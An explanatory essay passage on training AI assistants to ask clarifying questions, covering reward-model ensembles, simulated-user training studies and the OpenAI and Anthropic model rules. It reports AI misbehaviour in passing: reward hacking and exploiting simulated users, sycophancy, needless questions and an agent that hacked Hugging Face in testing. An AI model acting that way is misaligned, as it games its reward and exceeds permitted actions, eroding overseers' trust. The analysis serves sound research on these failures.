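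Using five reward models instead of one increases the computation for training by roughly two-thirds, if all the networks are the same size. If one pass over a response is one unit of computation, writing the response takes one unit, the reference model takes another, and the training update takes about three. One reward model brings the total to about six units, and five bring it to about ten. The increase in time could be smaller, because a reward model reads a finished response all at once and several can run in parallel.

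Pretraining each ensemble member separately would cost far more than fine-tuning extra copies of an existing network, which is fairly cheap. The best ensembles in the Google experiments needed five separate pretraining runs, for networks with at most 3 billion weights. Few companies would pretrain a frontier model five times to get more varied reward models.

Researchers have therefore looked for ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small scoring layers (heads) on one shared network, and reports that this counters overoptimisation much as three full models do. Sharing more of the network may reduce useful disagreement among the ensemble's members. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that gave each member its own small set of extra weights throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than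 ensembles whose members differed only in their heads.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that ensembles are of limited practical use because they require training and running several models. Their method uses one reward model and measures how much its final layer would have to change before a response's score fell from above the group's average to below it. Responses that a small change would switch count for less in training. In most of their tests, the method did better than an ensemble with the variance rule.

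### Weight averaging in Gemma

A developer can also compress an ensemble into one model. WARM (weight averaged reward models) fine-tunes several reward models and then averages their corresponding weights. If a reward model's score were a weighted sum of a response's features, the averaged model would give exactly the mean of the original scores. For neural networks, the match is only approximate and depends on the models staying close to one another. They therefore start from the same pretrained network, which rules out the differences in pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

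| Method | Reward models to train | Models to run during RLHF | Measures disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1 | 1 | no |
| Ensemble of k models | k | k | yes |
| One network with k heads | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Weight averaging | k | 1 | no |

Averaging should cancel some of the errors that only one or two of the models make. But it removes the measure of uncertainty, as Hahami and colleagues point out. In the simple additive case, the averaged model would give edit A a 6 and prefer it to B, with no sign that one of the original models had scored it 2.

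The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google DeepMind used an improved version of WARM in the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion weights. Google trained the averaged reward models on human feedback and combined them with rewards for running code and for correct answers to mathematics problems. The report's experiments are mostly about the architecture, so they don't show how much WARM contributed.

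Google has also used a more literal "ensemble of reward models". The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes translation models trained on five measures, including two learned estimates of translation quality, an AI judge of whether the text sounds natural, and a general reward model. Each measures something different, and the training adds their signals together without penalising disagreement. Scores on one of the quality estimates, which Google also used for testing, improved for all 55 language pairs. Professional translators preferred the new models on most of the ten pairs they checked, but saw no gain from English to German and a decline from Japanese to English.

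In both cases Google adopted the part of the idea that fits easily into production. Scoring with averaged weights takes no more compute than scoring with a single reward model, and adding up several measures is a small change to an existing reward. Neither report describes a policy that avoids responses because the reward models disagree about them. Outsiders can't tell whether Google trains its closed Gemini models to do this.

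### Why this is not an assistance game

An ensemble that measures disagreement can produce behaviour that looks like caution about the user's goal. Suppose three reward models score an edit for directors 9, 9 and 3, because the raters imagined different readers, and score a simple spelling correction 5, 5 and 5. Under the minimum rule, the policy learns to correct the spelling. An assistant that was unsure about the readers might do the same, but it would then watch what the user did next to choose a fuller edit. The policy has no next step to prepare for. If enough extra comparisons brought the three scores together, the policy would lose even its caution, although the readers would still be unknown.

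In an assistance game, uncertainty about the readers makes asking about them more valuable. But with a cautious ensemble, uncertainty about a response's score can only lower that score, even when the response is a question such as "Who will read it?" If raters rarely saw such questions, the models may well score them differently, and the policy would learn to ask less.

Gleave and Irving tried using an ensemble to select comparisons on which its members disagreed, which is the closest an ensemble comes to asking people what they want. Paid raters judge those comparisons during training, and their answers improve the reward model's estimate of what raters like. The policy learns to be careful with scores that may be wrong, but its reward gives it no reason to ask a user who the report is for.

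## Training chat assistants against simulated users

If an assistant's reward depends on what happens after the user replies, the assistant has a reason to ask questions, such as who will read a report. At the end of their Minecraft paper, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a way to train a chat assistant with this kind of reward. Messages are the actions, and the state is the conversation so far. The hidden goal θ is a written description of a task, which the developer draws from a large collection. One language model reads the description and plays the user, while the assistant sees only the messages. When the user ends the conversation, another model checks the conversation against the description to judge whether the assistant completed the task.

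The assistant learns to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D,\ c\sim(\pi,\,U_\theta)}\big[\,r(c;\theta)\,\big].$$

D is the collection of tasks, U_θ is the simulated user with goal θ, c is the conversation between this user and the assistant π, and r is the judge's score. The same conversation can earn different scores under different goals, as in an assistance game. The simulated user follows a fixed policy, so the game reduces to a POMDP, as it did in Minecraft.

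In the report example, the description might say that the directors will read only the first page. The simulated user types "clean up this report" and mentions the directors only if the assistant asks or gets the edit wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this training to encourage clarifying questions, especially when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages. They also expect less deception, because an assistant that fools the simulated user still gets a low score from a judge who knows the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant can score higher by finding bugs the user would miss.

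Laidlaw and colleagues didn't build this system, but other groups have built most of its parts.

### Scoring a response by what follows it

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score each response by the conversations it is likely to lead to. If h is the conversation up to the user's latest message, m is the assistant's response and f is a possible continuation, the reward for m is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h,m,f;\theta)\big].$$

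To estimate this average, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for up to two more turns, and the program repeats the simulation three times. R* scores the whole conversation. It compares the final document, code or answer with a reference that the assistant can't see, subtracts a penalty for length, and adds an AI judge's score for how interactive the assistant was.

One of their examples shows why the continuation matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model writes a complete function that also deletes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks how the function should work. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the complete function. Both responses scored zero on a correctness check, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. After two more simulated turns, the question scored far higher, because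 the simulated user's answers led to a correct program.

Wu and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights on documents, code and mathematics. In simulated conversations, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 9.3% to as much as 14%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 11% to 16.5%. Without this training, the model reached only 11% on code and 12.5% on mathematics when instructed to be proactive. Scores for interactivity rose much more, but they are weaker evidence because interactivity was part of the reward. The judge was instructed to give top interactivity marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, so the training also rewards asking questions whether or not they improve the result.

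This may explain some needless questions. On a separate set of questions about short stories, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear questions, up from about 10%.

The approach also helped real people. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with one of three assistants: the original model, a version instructed to be proactive, or the trained assistant. Compared with the original model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with it than with the proactive version. Some participants said the proactive version kept asking the same questions. The trained assistant had a milder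 form of this fault, and one participant complained about having to repeat information.

### Counting the model calls

If each message and each judgement takes one call to a language model, single-turn training needs two calls per sample, one for the response and one for its score. A five-turn conversation needs 11 calls, five for the user's messages, five for the assistant's replies and one for the judgement.

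Lookahead adds many more model calls. In the set-up of Wu and colleagues, each simulated future takes five calls, two for user messages, two for replies and one for a judgement. Scoring a single response with three futures therefore takes 15 calls.

| What the training scores | User messages | Replies | Judgements | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response to one prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
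| Five-turn conversation, judged at the end | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Five-turn conversation, lookahead for every response | 35 | 35 | 15 | 85 |

These are upper limits because some simulated conversations end early. A method that compares two candidate responses at every turn, as DPO does, would need about 160 calls.

Calls to a large model take more computation than calls to a small one, so the totals are only a rough guide. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by a team at Berkeley, gives measured figures for training without lookahead. One run produced about 100,000 conversations and used eight GPUs for three days, or roughly 600 GPU-hours. Only two of the GPUs trained the assistant, while two ran the simulated user and four ran a pair of judges.

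The assistant in that experiment had 3 billion weights, while the simulated user had 14 billion and the judges had 24 and 32 billion. A frontier assistant would probably be larger than its simulated user and judges. If a simulated user with 14 billion weights were still good enough, most of the extra computation would come from the assistant, which has to write five replies for each score instead of one.

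### Changing only the simulated user

The Berkeley team wanted to know what makes a simulated user good enough for training assistants. They trained several assistants with the same starting model, judges, scoring instructions and algorithm, and changed only the simulated user. Most earlier work had told an ordinary language model to role-play a user. The team compared this with a model they fine-tuned on the user's side of about 270,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models.

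They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply. Each conversation has a checklist of about 11 things a good reply should do.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 53.6% |
| Role-playing after a real first message | 56.6% |
| The same, with varied personas | 57.7% |
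| The same, with a newer model of 32 billion weights | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages, 7 billion weights | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion weights | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion weights | 64.8% |

More realistic simulated users helped, but using a larger, more capable model to role-play the user made no statistically significant difference. The team suggests that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a real user. Fine-tuned models did improve with size, and the larger ones were also better at predicting what real users wrote.

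The human study gave a similar result. Each of 283 participants worked on a writing task for at least five turns, choosing the better of two assistants' side-by-side responses each time. The assistant trained with a role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained model and 57.3% against the other trained assistant. Both margins are statistically significant but modest.

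Training with a role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and predictable and to write well-organised messages, whereas real users phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. The assistant had evidently learned to handle its role-playing partner, much as a policy can learn to exploit a reward model.

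Wu and colleagues' good results with a role-playing user are harder to explain, since the Berkeley team borrowed its prompt from them. The difference may come partly from the reward, because Wu and colleagues compared the result with a reference answer and penalised length, while the Berkeley judges scored general helpfulness. The human studies also measured different things. People who rate an assistant after eight exchanges can give it credit for an early question that helped later, whereas people who choose between two responses at every turn may well prefer a draft to a question, even if the question would have led to a better document.

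The Berkeley experiment is also weaker evidence about hidden goals than its design suggests. The simulated user and the judges see a description of what the user wants, but the assistant doesn't. The descriptions are short summaries that another language model wrote after reading the real conversations. In one, the user wants to turn a website into a PDF, and the user already says so in the first message. With goals like these, the assistant can learn to handle realistic users while having little uncertainty about what they want.

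Training without any simulated user did about as well on WildBench. The team took real conversations, had the assistant write one reply at various points, and scored each reply with the same judges. This assistant satisfied 61.0% of the checklist items and was level with the assistant trained against the 14-billion-weight fine-tuned user in direct comparisons. It has an advantage on WildBench because the test also involves writing a single reply to a real conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant with multi-turn training was ahead by only about one to two points out of 100, and its training took several times as many model calls.

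### Why real messages don't settle what users want

Fine-tuning on more conversations should make a simulated user better at predicting what people type, but an assistance game needs it to predict what people type when they have a particular goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't be learned from behaviour alone.

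A person's behaviour can be modelled as the result of a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does. Observers see only the behaviour, and many combinations of R and p produce the same behaviour. If a user deletes a table of test settings, she may be writing for directors and have deleted it on purpose, or she may be writing for engineers and have deleted it by mistake. In the extreme case, someone who always does the best thing for R behaves exactly like someone who always does the worst thing for −R, and observing more of their behaviour wouldn't distinguish between them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that a person's only goal is to do whatever she in fact does. Developers therefore have to add assumptions about the kinds of mistakes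 people make.

In the Berkeley experiment, these assumptions came from the model that wrote the descriptions of users' goals. Suppose someone accepted a mediocre edit and left, and the model infers from the conversation that they wanted a light edit. The simulated user will then learn that people who want light edits behave this way. The real user may have wanted a thorough edit and given up, but nothing in the conversation would show this.

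Simulation avoids part of the problem because the developer assigns the simulated user's goal and therefore knows it. But a real person with that goal might not write the same messages. Developers can collect evidence on this by giving people a goal and recording what they do, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their Minecraft players. This works when the goal is to build from a blueprint, but someone told to want a career change may not behave like someone who really wants one.

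The human model can also be nearly right and still mislead the assistant. Suppose, as before, that 60% of users are writing for directors and 40% for engineers, and that 2% of those writing for directors add "make it punchy". The simulated user has learned that only 0.1% of those writing for engineers say this, but the true figure is also 2%. That is an error of less than two percentage points about a rare phrase, so it would hardly affect the model's average accuracy. An assistant that trained with this simulated user and then sees the phrase will be far too confident:

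$$\frac{0.6\times0.02}{0.6\times0.02+0.4\times0.001}\approx0.97.$$

The phrase in fact carries no information, so the correct probability is still 60%. With the earlier payoffs, the assistant expects 9.7 from editing for directors at once but gets 6 on average. Asking would have been worth 9.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in behaviour can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But they also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so a better model of people should lead to better inferences. The Berkeley results fit this, since the fine-tuned simulated users that predicted real messages best also produced the best assistants.

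The simulated user can become less accurate during training, however. The fine-tuned version learned from conversations people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. As the new assistant changes, it may take conversations in directions not found in that data, where the simulated user's replies become unrealistic and the assistant can learn to exploit them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* suggests starting from real conversations and simulating only a turn or two. But the assistant would then have less chance to learn that asking a question can help several turns later. Regularly collecting new conversations would avoid this trade-off, but it would require real people again.

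### Letting the simulated user give the reward

Judges took up half the GPUs in the Berkeley experiment. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) replaces judges with ratings from the simulated user. Before each new message, the simulated user writes private notes on the assistant's last response, including a rating from 1 to 5, and these ratings become the reward.

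They trained a small assistant, with 1.5 billion weights, in both ways. Training with an outside judge took 5.48 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and training with the simulated user's own ratings took 2.45 × 10¹⁹, or 55% fewer. Removing the judge's call after each of five replies reduces the number of calls by only a third, from 15 to 10, but computation fell further because the judge had 14 billion weights and the simulated user had 4 billion. The assistant trained on the user's ratings satisfied 41.4% of WildBench checklist items and the one trained on the judge's satisfied 41.1%, up from 28.8% before training.

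An ordinary role-playing model that also gave ratings reached 40.5%. This makes the value of realism less certain than the Berkeley results suggest. In the Berkeley experiment, fine-tuning gained about five percentage points over role-play with a real first message. The corresponding gain here was about one point, regardless of where the reward came from. The two experiments used different models and judges, so the size of the benefit probably depends on the set-up.

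The simulated user's ratings are estimates. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes for the training conversations, so the simulated user learned from Gemini's estimates of what real users had thought. Naous and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings of 909 conversations. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the size of the simulated user, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models.

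A more serious concern is that the ratings leave out faults a user wouldn't notice, because Naous and colleagues deliberately limited the notes to faults that a user could. This makes the simulated user more realistic but the reward less safe. A user who doesn't spot the error in her report's main table will be pleased to hear that the report is ready to send. In the sketch by Laidlaw and colleagues, a judge who knew the task would mark that answer down. A reward based on the user's own rating might encourage such answers, as the thumbs-up signal may have done for GPT-4o. The checklist test wasn't designed to detect this problem.

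### Users whose replies are incomplete

Training with a realistic user may still leave an assistant poor at noticing what it hasn't heard. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that book hotels and trains or handle retail customer service. They replaced a share of the sentences in a cooperative simulated customer's replies with a marker meaning the agent couldn't hear them. The customer kept the same goal and knowledge, and didn't know that anything was missing.

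In the booking tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on complete replies succeeded 85.5% of the time, but this fell to 74.6% when about 40% of the sentences were missing. Training with the same gaps barely helped, with the resulting agent succeeding 74.8% of the time. In customer service, the agent trained with gaps did slightly worse than the one trained on complete replies, 39.2% compared with 41.2%. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or removing more sentences as training went on, didn't help beyond normal variation between runs.

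When Bao and colleagues told the agents that replies might be incomplete, the agents asked five times as often after a gap, but their success rate changed by less than two percentage points. The researchers then returned to 150 moments in conversations where an important detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the missing words raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. Asking the user once, at that moment, to repeat them recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the cases that passed a later check. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%. To ask a useful question, an agent has to know which missing detail the task still needs, and the agents were bad at this. They listed as missing about half of the details they had already received.

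Part of the difficulty is that GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it penalizes a well-timed question if the booking fails and rewards a pointless one if the booking succeeds. Bao and colleagues have the agent write down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to get it. They then match turns from different attempts at the same task where these notes describe the same situation, and give more credit to the turns that led to better results. With 40% of sentences missing, a smaller booking agent trained this way succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the best ordinary GRPO version. In customer service, the improvement was large for the smaller agent but small for the larger one.

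The notes look a little like a belief about the user's goal, although they contain no probabilities and are often wrong. The improvement came from comparing similar situations. Agents that wrote the same notes but trained with ordinary GRPO did no better than agents without notes, and rewarding accurate notes didn't help. The experiment also makes missing information easier to notice than it usually is, because a user who forgets to mention the directors ordinarily leaves no sign that anything is missing.

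### A goal the program can check

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* avoids both the vague goals and the doubtful ratings by using a task where a program can measure what the assistant has learned from the user. It starts from long, detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model divides each description into separate details, hides between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrites the rest as a short request for an image. The simulated user has the full description but reveals a hidden detail only if the assistant asks about it. The assistant then writes its own full description, and its reward is the share of the hidden details that the description includes.

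A single reward at the end is enough to teach it which questions are worth asking. Let V_t be the expected quality of the best description it could write after t answers. The value of question t is the improvement V_t − V_{t−1}, and over q questions these improvements add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{q}(V_t-V_{t-1})=V_q-V_0.$$

V_0 depends only on the original request, so the assistant maximises the total value of its questions by maximising the quality of the final description. The training uses a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the distortion that can bias ordinary GRPO towards guessing over asking.

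The assistant was a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. When it could ask one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask any questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from learning to ask better questions.

The researchers also simulated impatient users, who stop answering after an unpredictable number of questions. They expected an assistant trained with these users to ask its most valuable questions first. In tests with impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the assistant trained with patient users. Both assistants also stopped too early when they could choose how many questions to ask. This is unsurprising, because training had fixed the number of questions and didn't penalize asking them. Neither assistant had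 to weigh the value of an answer against the user's time, which an assistance game is supposed to teach.

The assistant's skill carried over to conversations with real people. In 456 sessions, 76 participants described a photograph and answered questions until they decided to stop. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. The final images were also closer to the photographs, although the improvement was small on the scale used. The questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more per exchange. Participants' goal was also unusually clear because they could look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone asking for a better report may not know what she wants until she has seen a bad one.

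### How far the gap has narrowed

Published training recipes have started to include simulated users, though in a limited way. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3, describes using language models with different personas to play users in conversations with tool-using agents. An AI judge checked each conversation against a rubric for the task, and Moonshot kept the successful ones as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model can learn from these examples to ask for a missing order number. But this stage trains it to imitate successful conversations and doesn't reward it for how its own conversations turn out.

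According to Bao and colleagues, researchers commonly train and test tool-using agents with a simulated customer who has a task for the agent. The customer nearly always states every detail clearly, so the agent has little to stay uncertain about.

Some company researchers also know these methods. Microsoft employees worked on the system of Wu and colleagues, and Google Research employees worked on the simulated user that gives ratings. But the assistants in the experiments had only 1.5 to 8 billion weights, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. None of this work shows that a company has trained a released frontier model on the outcomes of conversations with users whose goals are hidden.

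The research systems have most of the structure that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, including the hidden task, the simulated user, the long conversation and a score that depends on the task. They leave out the search and the explicit predictions about the goal that made AssistanceZero work, and use ordinary policy training instead. That training failed in Minecraft but has worked better in these systems, perhaps because a pretrained language model can already hold a conversation and ask a question.

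Developers still have little reason to train this way, because they can get the same WildBench score by training on single replies in logged conversations, which takes two or three model calls per sample instead of 11. Real users might notice a difference over a whole conversation, but the Berkeley participants never tried the assistant trained on single replies.

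## Written rules and clarifying questions in deployed assistants

Commercial assistants already ask clarifying questions, although their developers haven't said that they train them on hidden goals. The assistants ask partly because each developer has written a document setting out when a model should guess, when it should ask and what it needs permission to do. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution.

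### Unclear requests in the Model Spec

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

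Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that receives an unclear request should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When it acts for the user, for example by sending emails or deleting files, it should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. In the 2026 version, according to thezvi, the model should cover each reading of an ambiguous request if possible, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative.

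Given "clean up this report", a robust answer might correct only the spelling, which suits any reader. A safe guess might be an edited copy for directors, with a first line that says who it is for. Stating the guess can be better than asking. In the earlier example, the right edit was worth 10, a question cost 1, and the readers were directors with a probability of 60%, so asking first was worth 9. Suppose the assistant edits for directors, says so, and the user loses 2 points of time if she has to correct it. The average is then

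$$10-0.4\times2=9.2.$$

Guessing openly is better than asking as long as the loss from a correction is less than 2.5. The assistant should ask before emailing the report to the whole company, because a mistake may be impossible to correct after that.

OpenAI's examples follow this pattern. In one, a user wants the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. In another, a user wants a business trip to London booked. The assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to approve them together. An agent that makes ten independent guesses, each 95% likely to be right, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Listing the guesses together lets the user check them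 all in one reply, with fewer interruptions.

OpenAI also supplies something like a prior. In the 2025 version of the Spec, it tells the model to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. The model therefore starts with the same guess about every new user, much as a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons does. To check such defaults, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world for *Collective alignment* (2025). Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with.

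The 2026 revision adds a section on adjusting that guess to the person. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user comparing job offers has previously said she wants predictable hours. The model may use this if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives several examples of when to ask. A user has told the assistant to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he then wants a chocolate fondant, the assistant should check once and order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask. An agent with permission to pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000 should still stop if the supplier's bank details have changed.

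Some clarifying questions have little to do with uncertainty about the goal. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user orders pad thai, and an old order confirmation from a restaurant includes the user's note about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask before adding a similar note to the new order, even though the user almost certainly wants one and adding it is free. The objection is about privacy, because the user told the restaurant about the allergy but never told the model. An assistant that only compared expected rewards would ask only if its rewards accounted for privacy.

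### From the document to the model

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec's main readers are people, and it leaves out the training recipes. OpenAI trains models towards the behaviour the Spec describes and tests them against it, and usually aims to keep the Spec no more than three months ahead of what its models do. No single method teaches all of this behaviour, because following instructions and expressing uncertainty, for example, may need different techniques.

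The company also defends detailed defaults on practical grounds, since an assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or plans for the output. OpenAI accepts that a model might work out the right behaviour with enough research and thinking, but says specific guidance is more efficient and predictable. This nearly explains why OpenAI would prefer written rules to inference about each user. But the argument is about the computation needed to run the model, and AssistanceZero's network acted well without any search after training.

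For assistance games, how the rules are used in training matters more than what they say. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI listed following the Spec among its reward signals. If a judge scores a single response against the rule about questions, the model learns to ask when the judge thinks it should. The score doesn't depend on whether the user's answer led to a better report. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it scores single responses this way or evaluates completed conversations.

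OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision, teach the wrong behaviour by accident, or miss rare situations. A model can also produce the right output in training for the wrong reason. It might learn that judges like questions during long coding tasks, and then ask them there even when nothing is unclear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said its models still didn't fully reflect the document, and that it was exploring new training methods to help them learn its values.

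### Trained commitment and calculated deference

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach to requests. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of what a person wants, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want a new argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that OpenAI writes rules for action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

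The two companies are closer on human oversight. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic gives safety this priority because training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A new section in OpenAI's 2026 revision requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

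In the off-switch game, an assistant defers only while deferring has the higher expected value. Anthropic instead wants a commitment to defer that doesn't depend on the model doubting its own judgement. The difference matters most when a model is confident and wrong, because its confidence would end any deference based on doubt. Carey argues for a separate shutdown module because of the same concern.

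OpenAI applies a similar rule to everyday tasks. Once the user and the assistant have agreed on what the assistant may do, it must not go further, even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. The email example gives a rough estimate of when such a rule helps. With a user who errs 5% of the time, an assistant that is correctly 95% sure loses about 0.24 per decision by waiting for approval. If its confidence is 95% but the true probability is 60%, waiting gains 1.6. The rule is therefore better on average if this kind of overconfidence affects more than about 13% of such decisions. That threshold would be lower if a mistake did more harm than the −5 email.

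The 2026 Spec departs further from the theory on what counts as a decision. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. In an assistance game, the assistant needs only a good enough prediction of θ, and the user's consent has no value of its own. On this point, the Spec is closer to the objection in *The Specification Trap* that some decisions belong to the user.

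However, a trained commitment is only as reliable as the training. The 2025 Spec prohibited hacking without explicit authorisation, yet OpenAI later disclosed that during testing an agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions the incident as background to the October revision. An assistant with a sound belief about the goal and accurate payoffs could also work out whether to ask in situations unlike its training, while a trained habit has to generalise from examples. Developers could combine the two, using beliefs about the goal to choose everyday questions and a fixed commitment to ensure that the assistant accepts correction.

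### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. The company's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often as tasks got harder, but Claude's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

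Anthropic then used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
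| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request. Asking the user to choose between approaches or give approval can also reveal what the user wants, so the share that concerned the user's goal could be anywhere from 13% to 59%. Another third were for test results, credentials or similar things that the agent needed regardless of the goal.

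Anthropic thinks the increase with complexity suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures. Complex tasks also involve more decisions than simple ones, so an agent that asks twice as often on them could still be asking about a smaller share of those decisions.

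Usage data also can't show what would have happened without a question. If a user picks the first of two approaches, we can't tell from the log whether Claude would have picked it anyway. Anthropic could test this by having the agent record its own choice before it asks. If users agreed with that choice 95% of the time, most of the questions changed nothing, though some might still be worth asking before a risky step. Questions that Claude should have asked but didn't are even harder to find in the data. Some of the 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections may point to them, but a user who doesn't notice a wrong assumption won't interrupt.

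The figures cover one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from reading the underlying sessions to check Claude's classifications.

### The price of a question

Questions cost more when the user has stopped watching. Half of Claude Code's turns end within about 45 seconds, while the user is probably still at the screen. But the longest turns, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that stops after 20 minutes may wait an hour for a reply. If the right edit is worth 10 and a question costs c, the assistant should ask when its probability for the likelier reader is below

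$$1-\frac{c}{10}.$$

When the penalty for asking is 1, the threshold is 90%, as in the earlier example. If the assistant has to wait overnight for an answer and the penalty is 5, the threshold falls to 50%, so it should guess if it is 60% sure.

Small interruptions add up too. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later usage study by Anthropic, so one needless question every ten minutes would come to 120 a week.

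Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. OpenAI warns in the 2025 Spec that asking people to confirm trivial actions may train them to confirm everything. In the off-switch example, if the user approves every email, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once, and it also adds a delay. Anthropic's data show that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it 750 times. The experienced users still pay attention, since they interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to prefer watching for mistakes to answering requests for permission.

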